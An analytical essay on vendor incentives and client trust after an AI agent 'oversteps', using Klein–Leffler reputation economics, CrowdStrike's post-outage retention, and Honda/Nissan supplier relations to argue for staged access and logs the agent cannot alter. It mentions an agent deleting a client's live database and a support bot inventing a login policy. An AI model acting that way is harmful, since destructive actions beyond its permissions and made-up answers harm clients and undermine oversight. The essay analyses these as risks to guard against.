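A client's behaviour after the renewal gives some clues to its reasons.

| What to look at | Leaving costs too much | Rivals seem just as risky | Trust has returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Stays narrow | Stays narrow for every vendor's agent | Widens again |
| Monitoring | Stays heavy | Stays heavy for every agent | Eases as good results build up |
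| Contract length | Short, unless a discount makes up for it | Short | Long, without a special discount |
| Spending | Flat, with new projects going elsewhere | Flat, with risky work going back to staff | Grows into new kinds of work |
| A safer rival appears | Stays until switching gets cheaper | Leaves | Probably stays |

Access is the best of these clues, because a client that gives an agent more power over its data makes itself more vulnerable to the vendor. But an engineer may widen access because she is in a hurry, and a reviewer may stop checking the logs because he is bored. Spending is the easiest to measure and probably the least informative, since it also rises when the client has more work.

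### The profit a vendor could lose

A client's reasons for staying also affect how careful the vendor will be. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, imagined a market where no courts enforce contracts, managers place no value on honesty, and customers can't judge quality before they buy. A firm that sells poor goods as good ones makes a one-time gain, but every customer hears about it and stops buying. The firm therefore keeps its promises only if its future profits, discounted to today's value, exceed the gain from cheating.

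When competition pushes the price down to cost, the firm has no future profit to lose, so it always cheats. Customers who want quality therefore have to pay more than cost. Klein and Leffler credit an early version of this idea to Adam Smith, who observed that goldsmiths earned more than other workers of equal skill because people trusted them with precious metals. A client that bargains its vendor down to the lowest possible fee may weaken the vendor's reason to be careful.

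*Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) defines a relational contract as an informal agreement that lasts because both sides value their future dealings. It can cover matters that both sides can observe but can't prove to a court, or that would cost too much to write down in advance. The paper cites a 1,700-page contract between General Motors and the United Auto Workers in which informal agreements still had to fill important gaps. The booking firm could tell whether the vendor's engineers made a real effort to help after the deletion, but would struggle to prove in court that they hadn't.

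### A limit on what safeguards are worth

A simple formula applies this reasoning to an agent's safeguards. If the vendor cares only about its profit from one client, it will keep paying for them as long as they cost no more per year than

*p* × *q* × *δR* ÷ (1 − *δ*).

Here *p* is how much skipping the safeguards for a year raises the chance of an overstep, and *q* is the chance that the client leaves after an overstep. *R* is the vendor's yearly profit from the client after paying for the safeguards. The discount factor, *δ*, is what a dollar next year is worth to the vendor today. If *δ* is 0.9, next year's dollar is worth 90 cents and the following year's is worth 81 cents. Keeping the client is worth *δR* ÷ (1 − *δ*) today, which is the sum of the discounted profits from all future years.

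With a yearly profit of $100,000 and a discount factor of 0.9, the vendor's future profit from the client is worth $900,000. Suppose that dropping the safeguards adds a 5% chance of an overstep. If the client is sure to leave after one, the vendor will spend up to 0.05 × $900,000 = $45,000 a year on safeguards. If the client has only a 20% chance of leaving, the limit is $9,000. A safeguard that costs $20,000 a year is therefore worth buying only in the first case, although it prevents the same harm in both.

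Bargaining can have as large an effect. If the client negotiated the vendor's profit down from $100,000 to $20,000, the limit would fall to $9,000 even if the client were sure to leave. A vendor that badly needs cash this year may also care much less about future profit. At a discount factor of 0.5, the client is worth only $100,000 to that vendor, and the limit is $5,000.

### What lock-in does to the incentive

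A client that finds it hard to leave is less likely to do so after an overstep (a lower *q*), so its vendor has less reason to prevent oversteps. Lock-in may also let the vendor charge more, which raises *R* and gives it more reason to prevent them. Suppose lock-in raises the vendor's yearly profit from $100,000 to $150,000 but cuts the chance of losing the client after an overstep from 50% to 10%. The limit on safeguard spending still falls, from $22,500 to $6,750. In Klein and Leffler's market, extra profit makes a firm careful because the firm could lose it. A vendor is unlikely to lose its profit from a captive client, so that profit gives it less reason to be careful.

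A client that believes all agents are equally dangerous has little reason to switch vendors, even if it could do so in an afternoon. Its vendor therefore has less reason to prevent the next mistake. A very forgiving client can create the same problem. Eckerd and colleagues found that strong relational norms softened the loss of trust after a mistake, which helps the relationship survive but may also weaken the vendor's incentive to prevent another.

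However, a client can keep its vendor careful without leaving after every overstep. Suppose the yearly chance of an overstep is 1% with safeguards and 6% without, and the client investigates each one and leaves only if the safeguards were missing. Going without safeguards then raises the vendor's yearly risk of losing the client from zero to 6%. The limit becomes 0.06 × $900,000 = $54,000, compared with at most $45,000 if the client left after any overstep. This works only if the client can find out whether the safeguards were running, which is another reason to insist on a log that the agent can't alter.

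The vendor also has to be worse off under whatever arrangement would replace a close partnership with the client. Baker and colleagues show that an informal agreement inside a firm may be impossible to sustain if the parties can fall back on an acceptable market deal after one of them breaks it. Similarly, a vendor has little to fear if an angry client ends the partnership but keeps a standard subscription at nearly the same price.

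### Other clients

The formula leaves out the vendor's reputation with other clients, which can matter more than losing the client it harmed. The vendor in the earlier example, which has 1,000 clients, could build a $5 million safeguard that would prevent five deletions a year. Because its liability is capped, the safeguard would save it at most $600,000 in payments.

Suppose each client is worth $900,000 to the vendor in future profit. If every client that suffered a deletion left, the safeguard would also preserve $4.5 million of business a year, and its total benefit of $5.1 million would just cover its cost. If only one in five of those clients left, the total benefit would be $1.5 million, and the safeguard would have to prevent another $3.5 million in losses from reputational damage. The vendor would then build it only if it expected the reputational damage from each deletion to drive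 away, on average, about 0.8 of another client. A deletion that made the news could easily do that, but one known only to the vendor and its client would not harm the vendor's reputation.

Klein and Leffler assumed that all customers share what they know at no cost. They note that when customers share less information, they have to pay a larger premium over cost to keep a firm honest. They also assumed that a firm caught cheating can't start again in the same industry under a new name, but a software vendor might be able to.

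Their managers are also more cynical than many real ones. A vendor's engineers may keep up the safeguards out of pride in their work, even if it isn't profitable. But a vendor that underestimates the chance of an overstep will spend too little on preventing it, however much it wants to keep the client.

### CrowdStrike's customers after the outage

In November 2024, four months after CrowdStrike released a faulty update, its chief executive, George Kurtz, said that customers were staying with the company as their "trusted cybersecurity platform of choice", Cybersecurity Dive reported. He cited gross retention, the share of existing subscription revenue a company keeps, ignoring any growth. It had fallen by less than half a percentage point and was still above 97%.

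Net retention, which also counts what the same customers add to their subscriptions, fell much further, from 119% to 112% in the year to January 2025, according to CrowdStrike's annual report. By the end of that year, customers who had been paying $3.44 billion annually were paying about $3.85 billion, roughly $240 million less than they would have paid at the earlier rate. Half a percentage point of gross retention on the same base is worth about $17 million. Nearly all the customers stayed, but they increased their spending by much less than before.

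The outage may not explain the whole $240 million, and CrowdStrike's compensation accounts for some of it. The company's "customer commitment packages" included discounts, extra software modules, professional services, flexible payment terms and longer subscriptions. If a customer that pays $120,000 for 12 months gets another three months free, its annual rate falls to $96,000, even though the customer is no more likely to leave.

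The packages cost CrowdStrike much less than the outage cost its customers. *Story Stocks*, a stock-market commentary, puts the packages' cost at about $11 million of revenue in the quarter to April 2025, with another $10–15 million expected in each of the next three quarters. The total for the year is $41–56 million, or about 1% of the revenue CrowdStrike (2025) forecast, and excludes any cost from earlier months. Delta alone put its net loss from the outage at $500 million.

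Giving away software modules can also make customers more dependent on the vendor. On CrowdStrike's November 2024 earnings call, an analyst suggested that customers using more modules would find it "increasingly difficult to leave the platform" and expected this to improve retention, according to Alacra Store's *Q3 2025 CrowdStrike Holdings Inc Earnings Call*. In its results for that quarter, CrowdStrike described customers who accepted the packages as choosing to "deepen their relationship" with the company. Both descriptions could be true, but a refund would have compensated customers without making it harder for them to leave.

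Morningstar reported that sales to large companies were taking 15% longer than a year earlier, probably because boards were examining them more closely. CrowdStrike warned investors that customers might still leave later, since their contracts typically ran for twelve months or more. Its recurring revenue figure also included customers whose contracts had expired but who were still negotiating a renewal, so it didn't separate undecided customers from those that had stayed.

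Customers don't seem to have left CrowdStrike in large numbers afterwards. Its net new recurring revenue, the amount by which its annual subscription revenue grows in a quarter, was $153 million in the quarter to October 2024. It rose to $265 million a year later (CrowdStrike, 2025) and $419.2 million in the quarter to October 2026 (24/7 Wall St., *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal*, 2026).

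For the quarter to July 2026, CrowdStrike reported that both retention rates had risen and that new customers had brought in a record amount. Lock-in can't explain the new customers, who were free to choose a rival. But most of them presumably weren't CrowdStrike customers during the outage, so their purchases don't show that the customers it harmed had forgiven the company. Demand for security software may also have grown for other reasons.

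These figures are at best a rough guide to what an AI vendor's clients would do. A substantial majority of CrowdStrike's customers sign up for more than a year, and replacing security software on thousands of computers is a large project. A small firm that pays for a coding agent by the month can leave much sooner and keep the code the agent has written, so its decision to stay is somewhat better evidence of trust. Jason Lemkin kept building on Replit, and some of Anysphere's customers reportedly cancelled after its support bot invented a login policy, but the accounts of these cases don't include retention rates.

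AI vendors could measure trust more directly than CrowdStrike's accounts do. A vendor could report how many clients renewed after an overstep, and how many similar clients renewed without having had one. It could also report how many of the affected clients let the agent run commands without approval before the overstep and six months after it. If the affected clients renewed at the same rate as the others, but fewer of them let the agent run commands without approval than before, the vendor would know that it had kept its clients without regaining their trust.

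### How much trust should a client restore?

If the booking firm's trust were completely repaired, the firm could repeat its mistake of giving the agent a password that opens the live database.

Stevens, MacDuffie and Helper (2015), in *Reorienting and Recalibrating Inter-organizational Relationships*, argue that companies should aim for an optimal level of trust. They describe the benefits as an inverted U, rising as trust grows and then falling. A firm that trusts too little spends too much on protecting itself and underestimates its partner, while one that trusts too much stops gathering information and overlooks poor work. They developed this argument from interviews with Nissan, Honda and their suppliers between 1992 and 2012.

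Nissan had both problems in turn. Until the late 1990s it bought from affiliated suppliers almost regardless of how they performed. The suppliers' prices rose above world levels, and Nissan lost money in nine years of the 1990s. In 1999 Carlos Ghosn, who later became Nissan's chief executive, announced that the company would sell its shares in all but four of nearly 1,400 affiliated companies. It would also cut the number of suppliers from 1,145 to 600 and require the rest to reduce their costs by 20% in three years.

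The suppliers accepted this at first because they expected to share in the recovery. But when Nissan met its targets a year early, Ghosn demanded further cuts without acknowledging what the suppliers had done. They felt betrayed and became unwilling to invest in the relationship. When steel ran short in 2004, the steelmakers gave Nissan the lowest priority, and it had to stop production at plants in Japan for a total of seven days.

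After an overstep, a client could likewise go from trusting an agent too much to trusting it too little. The booking firm trusted the agent with too much before the deletion, or at least never considered the danger. If it then made an engineer approve all 2,000 of the agent's daily commands, it would be paying for an agent that saved hardly any work.

When Honda built up a network of suppliers in the United States, it gave a new supplier a small order that required little investment, and moved on to larger projects as the supplier proved itself. It sent its own staff into suppliers' factories to monitor the work and to teach. For most parts it also used two suppliers, so it could compare them and move orders from one to the other.

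One of these suppliers, Donnelly, had never painted anything when Honda encouraged it to make painted door mirrors. After a year of quality problems, Honda considered switching suppliers. Donnelly protested, and Honda offered to buy mirrors for a second car model from it if it invested in a modern paint line. Honda also helped it a great deal. In the second year, the plant won productivity awards from Honda and attracted orders from Ford and Toyota.

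Stevens and colleagues call these frequent small adjustments "recalibration". They recommend that a firm that has trusted its partner too much make its trust conditional on progress with a specific problem, rather than decide the partner is bad. For example, the booking firm could agree to let the agent read live records once the vendor has shown that the agent can't change them.

The evidence comes from only two carmakers, Honda and Nissan, and Honda had the advantage of growing orders to give its suppliers while Nissan was in crisis. The researchers also chose which Honda suppliers to study from a list that Honda drew up. Stevens and colleagues define optimal trust from the buyer's point of view, and the buyers in their cases were often larger than their suppliers. They leave open whether a weaker party can start this process. A firm of thirty people can't send its staff into the vendor's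 offices, but it can decide what each password gives access to.

### Widening access with good conduct

The booking firm could restore the agent's access in steps. At first the agent would work only in a test copy. It could then read live records, later change them with an engineer's approval, and eventually make reversible changes on its own. The firm would write down in advance what the agent has to do to reach each step, so that the decision doesn't depend on a friendly account manager or a looming deadline.

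One possible test is how many jobs the agent completes without an overstep. If an agent overstepped on 1% of jobs, it would complete 300 jobs without an overstep only about 5% of the time, so a clean run of 300 is fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1%. Equally strong evidence that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean jobs. This assumes that later jobs resemble earlier ones, so the count should start again when the vendor changes the language model or the client gives the agent a different kind of work.

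Even 3,000 clean jobs may not be enough, because the agent could still overstep as often as once in 1,000 jobs. At that rate, a client that would lose $2 million per overstep would lose an average of $2,000 per job. If a separate backup limited the loss to $100,000, the average would be $100 per job, which is still more than many routine jobs are worth. The client should therefore base each step on both the agent's record and the damage it could do.

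Access also has to narrow again when something goes wrong. This gives a client that can't easily leave another way to influence its vendor. Suppose the client in the earlier example is sure to move half its work to another vendor after an overstep, halving the first vendor's profit. The first vendor would then spend up to $22,500 a year on safeguards, compared with $9,000 if the client had a 20% chance of leaving altogether. Using two vendors costs more and means watching two agents, but it makes the threat to move work more credible.
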